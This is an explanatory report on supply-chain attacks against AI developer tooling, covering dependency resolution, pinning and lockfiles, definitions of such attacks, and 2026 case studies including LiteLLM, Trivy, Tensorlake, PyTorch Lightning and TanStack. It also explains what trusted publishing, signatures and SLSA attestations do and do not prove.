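# Supply-chain attacks on AI developer tooling: SDKs, model libraries and the software that depends on them

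## Packages, AI libraries and what counts as a supply-chain attack

Developers assemble AI software largely from packages, which are versioned bundles of code that other people publish. A tool such as pip (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) downloads them from a registry, the public service that stores them. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. For people who build with AI, the trusted software is often a package, and an attacker who gets malware into a popular one can reach anyone who installs it in the ordinary way, even if they are careful.

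### What one installation does

Suppose a developer wants her Python program to send questions to OpenAI's models. She installs OpenAI's software development kit (SDK) with a short command that names one package. An SDK is a package for using a particular service, in this case OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs reach its models.

The documentation of pip divides what follows into four stages. pip works out what she asked for. It resolves the dependencies, which means settling what other packages the request calls for and in which versions. It builds those that arrive as source code, and then it installs the lot, dependencies before the packages that need them. In October 2026 part of the resulting tree looked like this:

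```
her program
└── openai 3.41.0        sends requests to OpenAI's models
    └── httpx2           makes web requests
        ├── httpcore2    handles the connection underneath
        │   └── h11      implements HTTP/1.1, a web protocol
        └── anyio        helps a program do several things at once
```

OpenAI (2026) describes httpx2 as the SDK's default web client, and the httpx2 page on PyPI lists the layers below it. The developer chose `openai`, so it is a direct dependency of her program. The other four are transitive dependencies, which are packages installed because another package needs them. Five packages is a small dependency tree. According to *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022), there are usually dozens or hundreds of direct and transitive dependencies, far too many for one consumer to review.

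The packages she depends on also change. Until August 2026 the SDK used the web client httpx. Version 3.0.0 replaced it with httpx2, a fork that the team behind Pydantic (another Python package) maintains, so upgrading the SDK also changed who supplied its web client. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Python SDK 3.0.0*, a user works out the consequences. One was that the SDK began taking its list of trusted certificate authorities from the operating system instead of a Python package.

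Each package's author declares a version range for each dependency, meaning the set of acceptable versions, and pip fetches the latest version of a dependency such as httpx2 or h11 that fits the range. OpenAI's *pyproject.toml* for version 2.10.0 of the SDK, from December 2025, declares eight direct dependencies. The range for httpx runs from 0.23.0 up to, but not including, 1. The range for pydantic spans two major versions, and the range for sniffio, a small package, has no limits.

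Under that rule, if an attacker can publish a malicious version with the highest number in the range, the next fresh installation will fetch it without anyone choosing it. pip normally leaves an already installed version alone, so the danger falls mostly on new environments and upgrades. The latest version can also change often. OpenAI published 52 versions of its SDK between 12 August and 28 October 2026, about two every three days.

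The usual defence is pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or to the hash of one exact file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is altered. But pinning `openai` alone doesn't pin the packages it depends on. *httpx2 2.8.0.ebuild* (2026), a build recipe for the Linux distribution Gentoo, shows that httpx2 requires an exact version of httpcore2 but accepts any version of h11 from 0.16 upwards.

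A lockfile pins the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, direct and transitive. OpenAI's developers keep one for their own work on the SDK. *chore(internal): bump httpx dependency (#1990)* (2025), a change they recorded on GitHub, shows part of it, listing httpx 0.28.1, httpcore 1.0.2 and h11 0.14.0, each with a note of which package brought it in. The developers test against these fixed versions but ship the SDK with version ranges, because a library that required exact versions would clash with every other library that required different ones. Whoever builds the final application must therefore lock the versions.

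Adding hashes to a lockfile makes it stricter. In the hash-checking mode described in pip's *Secure installs* guide, every package in the dependency tree must have a hash, and pip stops the installation if one is missing, because a single unchecked package could let in malicious code. The hashes must also come from the developer's own file. PyPI supplies hashes with its downloads, but these don't protect against tampering, because someone who can replace a file there could also replace its hash. Even a complete set of hashes proves only that each file is the one the developer recorded. If a file was already malicious when its hash was recorded, pip will still accept it.

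### Other people's code, the developer's permissions

Installing a package can run its code. According to pip's documentation, an installation by default makes no checks against remote tampering and "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". When the code runs depends on the package's format. The guide *Use “pip install” safely* explains that a source package may run a setup script while pip builds or installs it. A prebuilt package (a "wheel") needs no such step, and its code usually runs only when a program imports it. If someone runs pip as administrator, pip keeps those privileges while it builds a source package, as zahlman points out in *Python packaging*.

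Either way, a stranger's code runs with the permissions of the person who typed the command. On a developer's laptop, those permissions usually cover source code, cloud credentials and the keys to paid AI models. OpenAI's SDK, a typical case, reads the user's API key by default from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to running programs. OpenAI recommends storing the key in a local settings file to keep it out of the source code. This helps prevent developers from publishing a key by accident, but a malicious package runs as the same user and can read both the variable and the file.

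Publishing is largely automated too. A build pipeline (CI/CD) tests the code, builds the package and publishes it. Traditionally, the pipeline or a human maintainer uploads new versions to the registry using a secret called a publishing token. Anyone who steals the token can do the same, so some projects now use trusted publishing, where the registry issues a short-lived credential to a named pipeline.

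### The kinds of AI tooling

AI developer tooling comes in a handful of kinds, and they differ a good deal in what they can reach.

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provider SDK | Connects a program to one company's models | OpenAI's Python SDK |
| AI gateway | Passes an organisation's requests to many model providers and holds the keys for them | LiteLLM |
| Training or inference library | Does the numerical work of training a model or running one | PyTorch, vLLM |
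| Agent framework | Gives a model tools and runs it step by step through a task | LangChain, CrewAI |
| Coding assistant | Reads, writes and often runs code on a developer's machine | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Model file | Stores a trained model's parameters; some formats can also carry code | Files on the Hugging Face hub |

Unlike packages, model files usually come from a model hub rather than from PyPI or npm. They belong here because developers who load them trust whoever uploaded them, much as they do when installing a package.

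A program that uses one provider's SDK may need only that provider's key, but a gateway needs the keys for every provider the organisation uses, so malware that infects it can collect them all at once. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, emphasises this risk. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in the argument, since it makes a competing product and ends the article by inviting readers to switch, but any gateway needs the keys for the providers it connects to.

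### An exact definition

People use "supply-chain attack" loosely, which makes counts of these attacks unreliable. *Threat Landscape for Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a usable definition that requires at least two attacks, one on a supplier and another that uses the first to attack a customer. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from ENISA's American counterpart, CISA, describes a narrower case, in which the attacker breaks into a vendor's network and corrupts the software before the vendor sends it out.

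ENISA's test excludes attacks that only exploit accidental vulnerabilities in a supplier's software. ENISA gives the example of Centreon, a French maker of monitoring software. For three years, a group that investigators identified as Sandworm broke into organisations through outdated copies of Centreon's product. Nobody had compromised Centreon, and its developers had not introduced the vulnerabilities on purpose. But an attacker who deliberately adds a vulnerability to somebody else's project has compromised that project, so Ladisa and colleagues count deliberately introduced vulnerabilities as malicious code.

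Theft of customer data from a supplier is another separate case, because the attacker harms the customers without sending them anything. CISA also distinguishes the "trusted relationship" attack, in which an intruder uses a supplier's existing connection to enter a customer's network, without needing to deliver anything through software.

The real disagreement is over impersonation, in which an attacker publishes a new package under a name that people will mistake for someone else's. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting such packages, classes them all as supply-chain attacks, whether the resemblance is lexical (a near-identical spelling), syntactic (`nmap-python` for `python-nmap`) or semantic (a name with a similar meaning). Ladisa and colleagues also count impersonation as a supply-chain attack. Their taxonomy groups 107 ways of getting malicious code into open-source software under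 three branches: creating a new malicious package, creating confusion with a real package's name, and subverting a real package. CISA includes an example too, a set of 2018 packages with names like "dajngo", aimed at people looking for the web framework Django.

ENISA looked at three incidents of this type from 2020 and 2021 and counted none of them as supply-chain attacks, because the attackers had compromised neither an existing package nor the registry. In one, a researcher uploaded npm packages under names that well-known companies used for their own components. The same technique can work on pip. If a developer tells pip to search a private index in addition to PyPI, pip gives neither index priority, so it may install an outsider's package that has the same name and a higher version number.

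ENISA is in the minority in separating fake packages from compromised ones, but its distinction is more useful for counting attacks. Ladisa and colleagues note that uploading a fake takes little effort because it requires no access to the real project, and they report that misspelt names were the most common route of attack, ahead of stolen maintainer accounts. A total that combines fakes and compromises could therefore double without any trusted package being compromised. The remedies also differ. Pinning protects a developer against a bad new version of the right package, but not against choosing the wrong package in the first place. It is therefore useful to distinguish three terms: compromise, the subversion of a real package or supplier, which is a supply-chain attack in the strict sense; vulnerability, an honest mistake; and impersonation, a fake.

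### Four test cases

A poisoned official release is easy to classify as a supply-chain attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recounts how, in March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They attacked the supplier, then used its package to steal from the people who installed it. CISA's definition, read literally, fits this case rather poorly because it refers to infiltrating a vendor's network, and the attackers needed only registry credentials. ENISA's definition fits easily because it counts a supplier's passwords and keys among the assets that an attacker can target.

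The fake DeepSeek packages are harder to classify because they look so much like a supply-chain attack. On 29 January 2025, amid the excitement about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a PyPI user named "bvk" uploaded two packages, `deepseeek` and `deepseekai`. The account was created in June 2023 and had no other activity. Positive Technologies, the security company that caught the packages, reports in *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* that they collected details of the user and the computer, along with environment variables, which often contain API keys, and sent them out through a commercial integration service. Comments in the code suggested to the researchers that an AI assistant had helped write it. The theft began only when a user who had installed a package ran the command that came with it.

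The exposure window, when someone could install the malicious version, was short. PyPI quarantined `deepseeek` after 29 minutes and `deepseekai` after eight, and SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* reports that PyPI's administrators removed both within the hour. Positive Technologies counted 222 downloads, but browsers, scripts and miscellaneous tools made 186 of them. The company's breakdown by country attributes 18 of the remaining 36 to software that copies all of PyPI and only 18 to pip. Nobody has published how many people then ran the command. The attacker impersonated DeepSeek without breaking into the company or altering anything it had published, and Positive Technologies called the attack relatively harmless.

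The third case also involves LiteLLM, a month after the poisoned release, and the two could easily be confused in headlines. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database dated 24 April, describes CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw. When the gateway checked a caller's key, it inserted the key's text into a database query, so a caller could send text that the database would treat as instructions. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on one standard severity scale, and an attacker needed no account to exploit it. Attackers did exploit it. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act.

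The LiteLLM flaw was serious, but it was a vulnerability rather than a supply-chain attack. LiteLLM's own developers wrote the faulty query by mistake, and attackers targeted running gateways directly. Hash checks would not have caught the flaw, because every hash would have matched. A team that had pinned an affected version would have kept the flaw until it changed the pin. In *Security Update*, a post about other flaws in the gateway, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, distinguish the March "supply chain incident" from later vulnerability reports. Their bug bounty pays up to $3,000 for a supply-chain compromise and up to $1,500 for unauthenticated access to protected data.

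Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, lost data in 2026 because a tool it used was poisoned. A company in that position is the customer in ENISA's scheme, and the theft is the second half of a supply-chain attack. Its clients are in a different position. If the attackers copied files that the company held for them, the clients have suffered a theft from a supplier, which can happen without anything malicious reaching their own machines. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. ENISA's list of 24 confirmed supply-chain attacks includes the 2021 breach of SITA, an aviation technology company, in which attackers took airline passengers' data from its servers. ENISA concedes that nobody knows whether the attackers went on to enter the network of Air India, one of the airlines, so the case is doubtful by the agency's own test. The classification is clear again if the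 company that lost data publishes software and the stolen data includes a publishing token, because the attackers can then poison that company's packages and begin a second supply-chain attack.

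## How an official package comes to carry malware

A registry accepts a new version of a package from anyone who presents the right credential, and pip or npm then delivers it to users as the official release. After a compromise, maintainers need to find out how the attacker gained the power to publish so that they can shut the attacker out. Users need to know when the planted code runs to work out whether it reached their secrets, because downloading a malicious package does not necessarily run its code.

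### How attackers gain the power to publish

Attackers can add malware to an official package by stealing a publishing token from its build pipeline. Unless the pipeline's owners isolate its jobs from one another, every tool that runs in it can read the token. A test program or a security scanner could then publish a release, just as the maintainer can. This is probably how the attackers compromised LiteLLM.

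Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account. Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a case from August 2026, when an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv and its related npm packages. GitHub stores the source code of many open-source projects and runs build pipelines for them through a service called GitHub Actions. The attacker added malicious code to the source, and the project's own pipeline built and published it, so the attacker didn't need to upload anything to npm.

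Much the same happened in October 2026 to Tensorlake, whose cloud service provides isolated environments for running AI agents and the code they write. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone pushed malicious files to the main branch of the company's source repository under a maintainer's name, starting at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. About a day later, the project's release workflow published them in version 0.5.144 of the Tensorlake SDK.

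An attacker with no credentials can sometimes get a project's pipeline to run outside code. Open-source projects let strangers propose changes, which GitHub calls pull requests, and a project can set its pipeline to test each one automatically. GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from tests of a stranger's code. But the `pull_request_target` trigger runs the workflow with the project's own privileges, which is useful for tasks such as labelling pull requests. If the workflow also runs files from the pull request, or pastes the pull request's title into a command, the stranger's code runs with those privileges. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises maintainers to avoid the trigger because it is so difficult to use securely.

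The best-known early case in AI software is Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for computer vision, which attackers compromised in December 2024. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) classifies the attack as a pwn request and compares it with the one on LiteLLM.

Attackers were still using the technique in May 2026, when they compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, in a campaign that also poisoned packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) summarises TanStack's own investigation. The attackers used a `pull_request_target` workflow to poison the pipeline's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. TanStack used trusted publishing, so there was no stored npm token to steal.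 Instead, malicious code running inside a legitimate job read a short-lived identity token from the machine's memory and used it to obtain permission to publish. The attack affected 84 versions of 42 packages.

The routes leave different traces. An attacker who uploads directly with a stolen token creates a version on the registry that has no counterpart in the project's source repository. Costa (2026), in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, lists seven compromises between 19 March and 30 April 2026 and reports that the attackers left no commits in any of the projects' main branches. In the keyv and Tensorlake attacks later that year, the usual pipeline published malicious code that was already in the source repository, so comparing the registry with the repository would have shown that they matched.

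### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

The LiteLLM compromise began in Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner, which checks software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines. A scanner has to read nearly everything in the environment where it runs, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that this makes it an unusually good place to hide a credential stealer.

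In late February 2026 an attacker exploited a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's pipeline and stole the access token of an automated account, aqua-bot. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once. The company later conceded, in a passage that Trend Micro quotes, that "attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

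On 19 March, at 17:43 UTC, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and to move nearly all the version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions. A tag is a label that points to one state of the source code, and whoever controls the repository can point it somewhere else. A pipeline that asked for an old version of trivy-action by its tag therefore received the attackers' code. The code collected secrets from the machine's memory and files, encrypted them and sent them away. Then the real scan ran and produced its normal output, so nothing looked wrong.

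LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy too. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the written version of a meeting with users, LiteLLM's founders name three weaknesses that together turned a bad scanner into a bad release:

- They had not pinned the version of Trivy that the pipeline ran.
- All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could reach credentials meant for the publishing step.
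- Those credentials were long-lived secrets stored in environment variables, so a thief could carry them off and use them later from anywhere.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* shows how much the scanner could access. The scanning job's logs list the names of more than 230 variables available to it, with the values masked. They include the credentials for publishing to PyPI, GitHub tokens, keys for three cloud providers, the addresses of production databases and API keys for dozens of AI services.

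How the attackers got in is less certain than most accounts suggest. Snyk and Trend Micro write that the malicious scanner took the token from a GitHub Actions machine, but LiteLLM's founders say everything ran on CircleCI, a different service. Boost Security found no use of trivy-action in LiteLLM's workflows. In every CircleCI log it sampled from 19 to 24 March, the pipeline had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. If Trivy was the source, a job or a developer's machine most likely fetched the poisoned version another way, such as through a direct download or a Docker image (a ready-made bundle of software).

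There is good evidence that the same attackers were behind both incidents. Snyk reports that the malware in Trivy and LiteLLM encrypted stolen data with the same public key, so whoever holds the matching private key can read the data from both. But the shared key doesn't show how the attackers got LiteLLM's token. The founders' current understanding is that they got it through the Trivy compromise, and PyPI accepts that explanation. It is probably right, but it hasn't been confirmed.

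On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They bypassed the project's release process, and neither version had a matching release on GitHub. In 1.82.7 they hid malware in the code for running LiteLLM as a gateway. Version 1.82.8 contained that copy and another in a file that Python runs whenever it starts.

The added file exposed the attack by crashing the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI research company FutureSearch. At 10:58 a plugin for Cursor, a coding assistant, fetched LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, without McMahon requesting it. He had kept his own project on an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but this didn't help because the plugin resolved its own dependencies. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) explains the crash. The malware launched a second copy of Python to do its work.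 Each new copy ran the malware on startup and launched another, until some 11,000 processes had overwhelmed the machine.

The attackers had made a programming mistake, and Trend Micro estimates that without it the theft might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at first concluded that the runaway processes were not malware and attributed them to a loop in its own tooling. McMahon kept asking, and by 11:40 they had identified the malicious file. Around noon he wrote to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers.

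The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and used it to close the public report of the malware at 12:49, according to Boost Security's records. Snyk counted 88 automated comments on the report, posted from 73 accounts within 102 seconds, most of them empty thanks. Users who went to the official project page for guidance would have found the report closed and filled with spam.

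### How long the malicious versions were available

Published figures for LiteLLM's exposure window range from about 40 minutes to three hours. The often-repeated figure of 46 minutes comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*.

| Source | Time of quarantine (UTC) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's founders | Not stated | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | About 13:11, counting from 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
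| Snyk | About 13:38 | About 3 hours |

The two short figures can't be right. McMahon checked whether version 1.82.8 was still on PyPI by downloading it into an isolated environment, and the download worked at 11:58, 33 minutes after the quarantine time his own company later reported. PyPI's figure fits the rest of the record much better. PyPI says the first report of malware came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the same minute FutureSearch logged its email to PyPI's security team. PyPI also carried out the quarantine, so it is the best source for when that happened. Snyk's figure of three hours is a rounder estimate of the same interval.

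The download counts differ in the same direction. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the 46-minute window it used, whereas PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole window. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, but anyone who relies on the shorter window will leave out more than half of the downloads.

An even longer period is safer when checking old logs. Dholakia and Jaffer advise anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to treat themselves as possibly affected. This leaves a margin, because the malicious versions were gone from PyPI shortly before 16:00. But package managers can later reinstall a copy cached on the user's machine without contacting PyPI, so FutureSearch recommends clearing their caches as well as deleting the package.

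The attack on LiteLLM lasted only two and a half hours, but users install the package 15 to 20 million times a week. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations during the attack did not pin a version and so took the latest one. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because its developers pin the image's dependencies.

### When the planted code runs

Whether downloading a malicious package leads to a theft depends on where in the package the attackers put their code. Four malicious releases from 2026 cover the main possibilities.

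| Release | When the malware runs | Someone who installed it and never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake SDK 0.5.144 | During installation | Exposed at once |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Whenever Python starts in that environment | Exposed the next time Python starts, for any purpose |
| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | When a program imports `lightning` | Safe, unless other software imported it |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | When a program imports the gateway code | Safe, and so is someone who used only the SDK |

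An npm package can include a "preinstall" hook, a command that npm runs before it installs the package. The attackers added one to the Tensorlake SDK that launched a credential stealer. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that a developer did not have to import the SDK or run anything on Tensorlake's service for this to happen. The isolation that Tensorlake sells did not prevent the theft because it confines only agents and the code they write, and developers install the SDK outside it, on their own laptops, servers and build machines.

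The victim sees little sign of trouble. StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, examined a similar hook in an npm package from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. The hook ran before the user saw any output, and the SDK worked normally afterwards. npm runs such hooks unless the user tells it to skip them.

Researchers spotted the malicious Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after it was published, far sooner than they spotted LiteLLM's. By then, the malicious files had been in the source repository for about a day. When malicious code runs at installation, fast detection protects only people who have not yet installed the package. The Tensorlake SDK averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes.

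PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises the training of AI models, has more than 11 million downloads a month. On 30 April 2026 attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its main package, `lightning`, with 19 extra lines near the top of the file that Python reads first when a program imports the package. According to Costa, those lines start a background task that downloads a program for running JavaScript and uses it to run an 11-megabyte credential stealer. Because the lines come so early, the theft begins even if the rest of the import fails.

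The second version followed 13 minutes after the first, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026). It did the same thing but displayed fewer messages. Sonatype interprets the change as an attempt to evade detection after scanners had flagged version 2.6.2, while Costa interprets it as someone manually tidying up their work. Both interpretations fit.

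Someone who installed one of these versions and deleted it before anything imported it should have lost nothing. But it can be hard to prove that nothing imported it, because a test suite, a notebook or another library can import `lightning` without the user typing its name. In an advisory included in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), Lightning AI, the company behind the library, tells anyone who installed an affected version to assume that the environment may be compromised and to replace every exposed credential.

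It remains unclear how the attackers obtained the right to publish Lightning. Costa found strong signs that they worked outside the normal pipeline. There was no matching release on GitHub, the files came from a machine with a much newer version of Python, and the attackers published only one of the three packages that the pipeline uploads together. The pipeline relied on a long-lived token, which could have leaked, but the evidence also fits a stolen account or an infected laptop. Lightning AI was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May.

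LiteLLM 1.82.8 carried malware that ran whenever Python started in an environment where the package was installed, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM. The attackers used a little-known feature of Python, which checks its installed-packages folder at startup for files ending in `.pth`. These files mainly tell Python where to find more code, but they can also contain a line of code for Python to run. The attackers added a `.pth` file with a line that launched the malware. Python's developers have discussed the danger of this feature for years, but have kept it because some legitimate packages depend on it.

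Sources disagree on whether installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. FutureSearch and Snyk write that it ran during `pip install`, while Boost Security and Trend Micro write that it ran each time Python started afterwards. The mechanism favours the second account, because pip is itself a Python program, and Python looks for such files as it starts, before pip puts the new one in place. The difference seldom matters in practice, because a build job generally starts Python again within seconds, and so does an editor that checks code in the background. McMahon's plugin fetched the package and launched Python in one step. Anyone who installed version 1.82.8 should assume that the malware ran.

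Version 1.82.7, released 13 minutes earlier, put far fewer people at risk because its malware ran only if a program loaded the gateway code. Developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models would not normally load that code, and FutureSearch counts them as unaffected. The gateway's operators had the most to lose because they kept all their providers' keys in one place.

### What the malware looked for

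The stealers in these packages collected much the same secrets. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories in the LiteLLM malware's search list. The secrets can be sorted into a few groups by what a thief can do with them.

| Kind of secret | What it gives a thief |
|---|---|
| Registry publishing tokens | The power to release new versions of the victim's packages |
| GitHub tokens and other Git credentials | Access to source code, and often to the pipelines that build it |
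| Cloud credentials (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | Access to servers, stored data and further secrets |
| SSH keys | Logins to other machines |
| Kubernetes credentials | Control of the system that runs an organisation's applications across many machines |
| Settings files and environment variables | API keys for AI models, database passwords and whatever else a developer has put there |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Money |

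The Tensorlake malware also took messaging data and the configuration files of AI coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Windsurf. If the LiteLLM malware found working Amazon credentials, it used them to query Amazon's service for storing secrets, so a team could lose its passwords even if it had kept them out of local files.

Some of the malware could also survive deletion of the package that carried it. On ordinary Linux machines, the LiteLLM malware tried to install a background service that contacted the attackers every 50 minutes for more programs to run. Where it found Kubernetes credentials, it tried to install the same service on every machine in the cluster. Trend Micro found this ability in the code but no confirmed case of its use across a cluster. The Tensorlake malware wrote settings into the source repositories it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened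 the project in Claude Code or VS Code.

### How one victim's secrets open the next project

Package maintainers are also package users. A maintainer who installs a poisoned package may have a token on the same machine for publishing a different one, and the credential-stealing malware will send that token to the attackers. They can then poison the second package, whose users include other maintainers. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials. Some of the malware now publishes the poisoned versions itself.

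The clearest example began with PyTorch Lightning. The day attackers poisoned it, they also published a malicious version of Intercom's npm package, which had about 360,000 weekly downloads according to Socket's *Intercom's npm Package Compromised in Ongoing Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* (2026). Intercom's advisory in OSV's database (2026) attributes the release to credentials from a compromised developer account and puts the exposure window at about 15:00 to 17:00 UTC. According to VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, Intercom told Socket that someone had installed pyannote-audio, a Python library for analysing speech, on a local machine, and that the library brought in the poisoned Lightning as a transitive dependency.

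VPN Central mentions only an installation, but Lightning's malware ran on import, so something on that machine presumably later loaded the library. Besides the npm package, the attackers released a malicious version of Intercom's package for PHP, another programming language. It was available that evening from about 20:53 to 22:37 UTC, according to an advisory in GitLab's database (2026). In one day, a theft from a user of a Python library for AI had led to malware for JavaScript and PHP developers, most of whom had probably never heard of Lightning.

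The evidence does not establish that each compromise that spring led to the next. Attackers poisoned the Python SDK of Telnyx, a telephone-services company, three days after LiteLLM. PyPI traces both attacks to tokens exposed through Trivy, rather than tracing the Telnyx attack to secrets stolen through LiteLLM. On that account, Trivy's poisoned version ran in many projects' pipelines at once, and the attackers worked through what it had collected. Boost Security thought in March that TeamPCP had more openings than it had time to exploit. Researchers connect the Lightning attack to the earlier ones by similarities in the malware, but no one has shown whose stolen credential made it possible.

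The time between a theft and its use also varies. TeamPCP poisoned Trivy about three weeks after the theft of the aqua-bot token, and LiteLLM at most five days after poisoned Trivy could first have reached LiteLLM's pipeline. Intercom's attackers took less than a day. A victim can prevent the next attack by revoking the stolen credentials before anyone uses them, but Aqua Security's experience shows that the revocation has to be complete. Replacing credentials doesn't help if an attacker can still read the place where the new ones are stored.

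The Tensorlake malware repeatedly checked whether the victim's stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim had revoked it, the malware could run code that Mishcon de Reya describes as designed to wipe the victim's home directory. A developer who revoked the token before disconnecting and cleaning the machine could therefore lose their files.

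## What a signed release proves about its contents

With trusted publishing, a project has no stored publishing token for attackers to steal. Projects can also sign their releases and attach provenance attestations, which are signed statements identifying the pipeline and source repository that produced a file. In 2026, attackers got malware through the official pipelines of TanStack (in May) and LiteLLM (in October), although both projects used trusted publishing. The checks worked correctly in both cases, because they test where a file came from and these files came from the official pipeline.

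### How trusted publishing works

A maintainer first registers a publisher with PyPI or npm, typically one workflow file in one GitHub repository. Every release then goes through the same exchange:

1. The release job requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short statement, which GitHub signs, of the repository and workflow that the job belongs to.
2. The job sends the token to the registry.
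3. The registry checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and workflow with the registered publisher.
4. If they match, the registry issues a temporary credential that covers only the projects registered to that publisher. On PyPI it lasts 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the new version.

A successful exchange proves that a job in the registered workflow made the publishing request. It doesn't prove that a maintainer started the job, that nobody had tampered with the workflow, or that the package's code came from the repository where the job ran, because a release job can fetch source code from elsewhere. The job's software can also read the identity token, so malicious code that gets into the job can use it.

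### What signatures and attestations add

The signer of a release computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes the file afterwards, the check fails. But a pipeline that holds a signing key will sign whatever it builds, so an attacker who controls the pipeline gets valid signatures without stealing the key.

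Keyless signing removes the need to store a signing key. The best-known system is Sigstore, an open-source project whose tool for signing container images is called cosign. The release job creates a single-use key pair and presents its identity token to Sigstore. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the workflow. The job signs the file and discards the private key, and a public log records the signature.

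A provenance attestation applies the same kind of signature to a longer statement, which normally includes the file's hash, the source repository and commit, and the build workflow. A user can check that the hash matches and the signature is valid, but must also decide whether the repository and workflow are the right ones. Software can check this only if someone has specified the expected repository and workflow.

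| Protection | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | A job in the registered workflow uploaded the file | Who controlled the job, and where it got the code |
| Signature with a stored key | Someone with access to the key signed this exact file | Who that was |
| Keyless signature | A job in the named workflow signed this exact file | Whether anyone had altered the workflow |
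| Provenance attestation | The named pipeline built this exact file, starting from the recorded source | Whether the source and the pipeline were in honest hands |

How far to believe an attestation depends on how hard it would be to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google proposed in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains, grades this in build levels:

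- **Level 0** gives no guarantees.
- **Level 1** requires the project to supply provenance, which may be unsigned. It helps to catch mistakes, but a forger would have little trouble with it.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service to run the build and sign the provenance. A developer's laptop no longer qualifies, and changing the file after the build breaks the link to its provenance.
- **Level 3** requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps. It expressly rules out cache poisoning, in which one build plants files that another build later uses.

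Even level 3 covers only the build. If a malicious commit reaches the right branch of the right repository, a level 3 service will build it and produce an accurate attestation. SLSA has since gained a separate source track, which grades a project's control over changes to its code.

### TanStack and the worm of 11 May 2026

At TanStack, the attackers' code got into the real release job through the poisoned cache and published with that job's identity token. Every check in the trusted publishing exchange passed correctly, because the token did belong to a job in TanStack's registered workflow. Sigstore accepts the same kind of identity, so malware in that position can also obtain a valid attestation that lists the project's real repository and a real commit. Those details would match what a user expected, and only the malware in the package would distinguish it from a clean build of the same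 commit. To find the difference, someone has to rebuild the package independently and compare the results, which works well only if the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file.

The attackers used one job's cache to influence another job and reached the credentials from inside the build, both of which SLSA level 3 is supposed to prevent. This is a reason to check which level a pipeline meets as actually configured before relying on its attestations.

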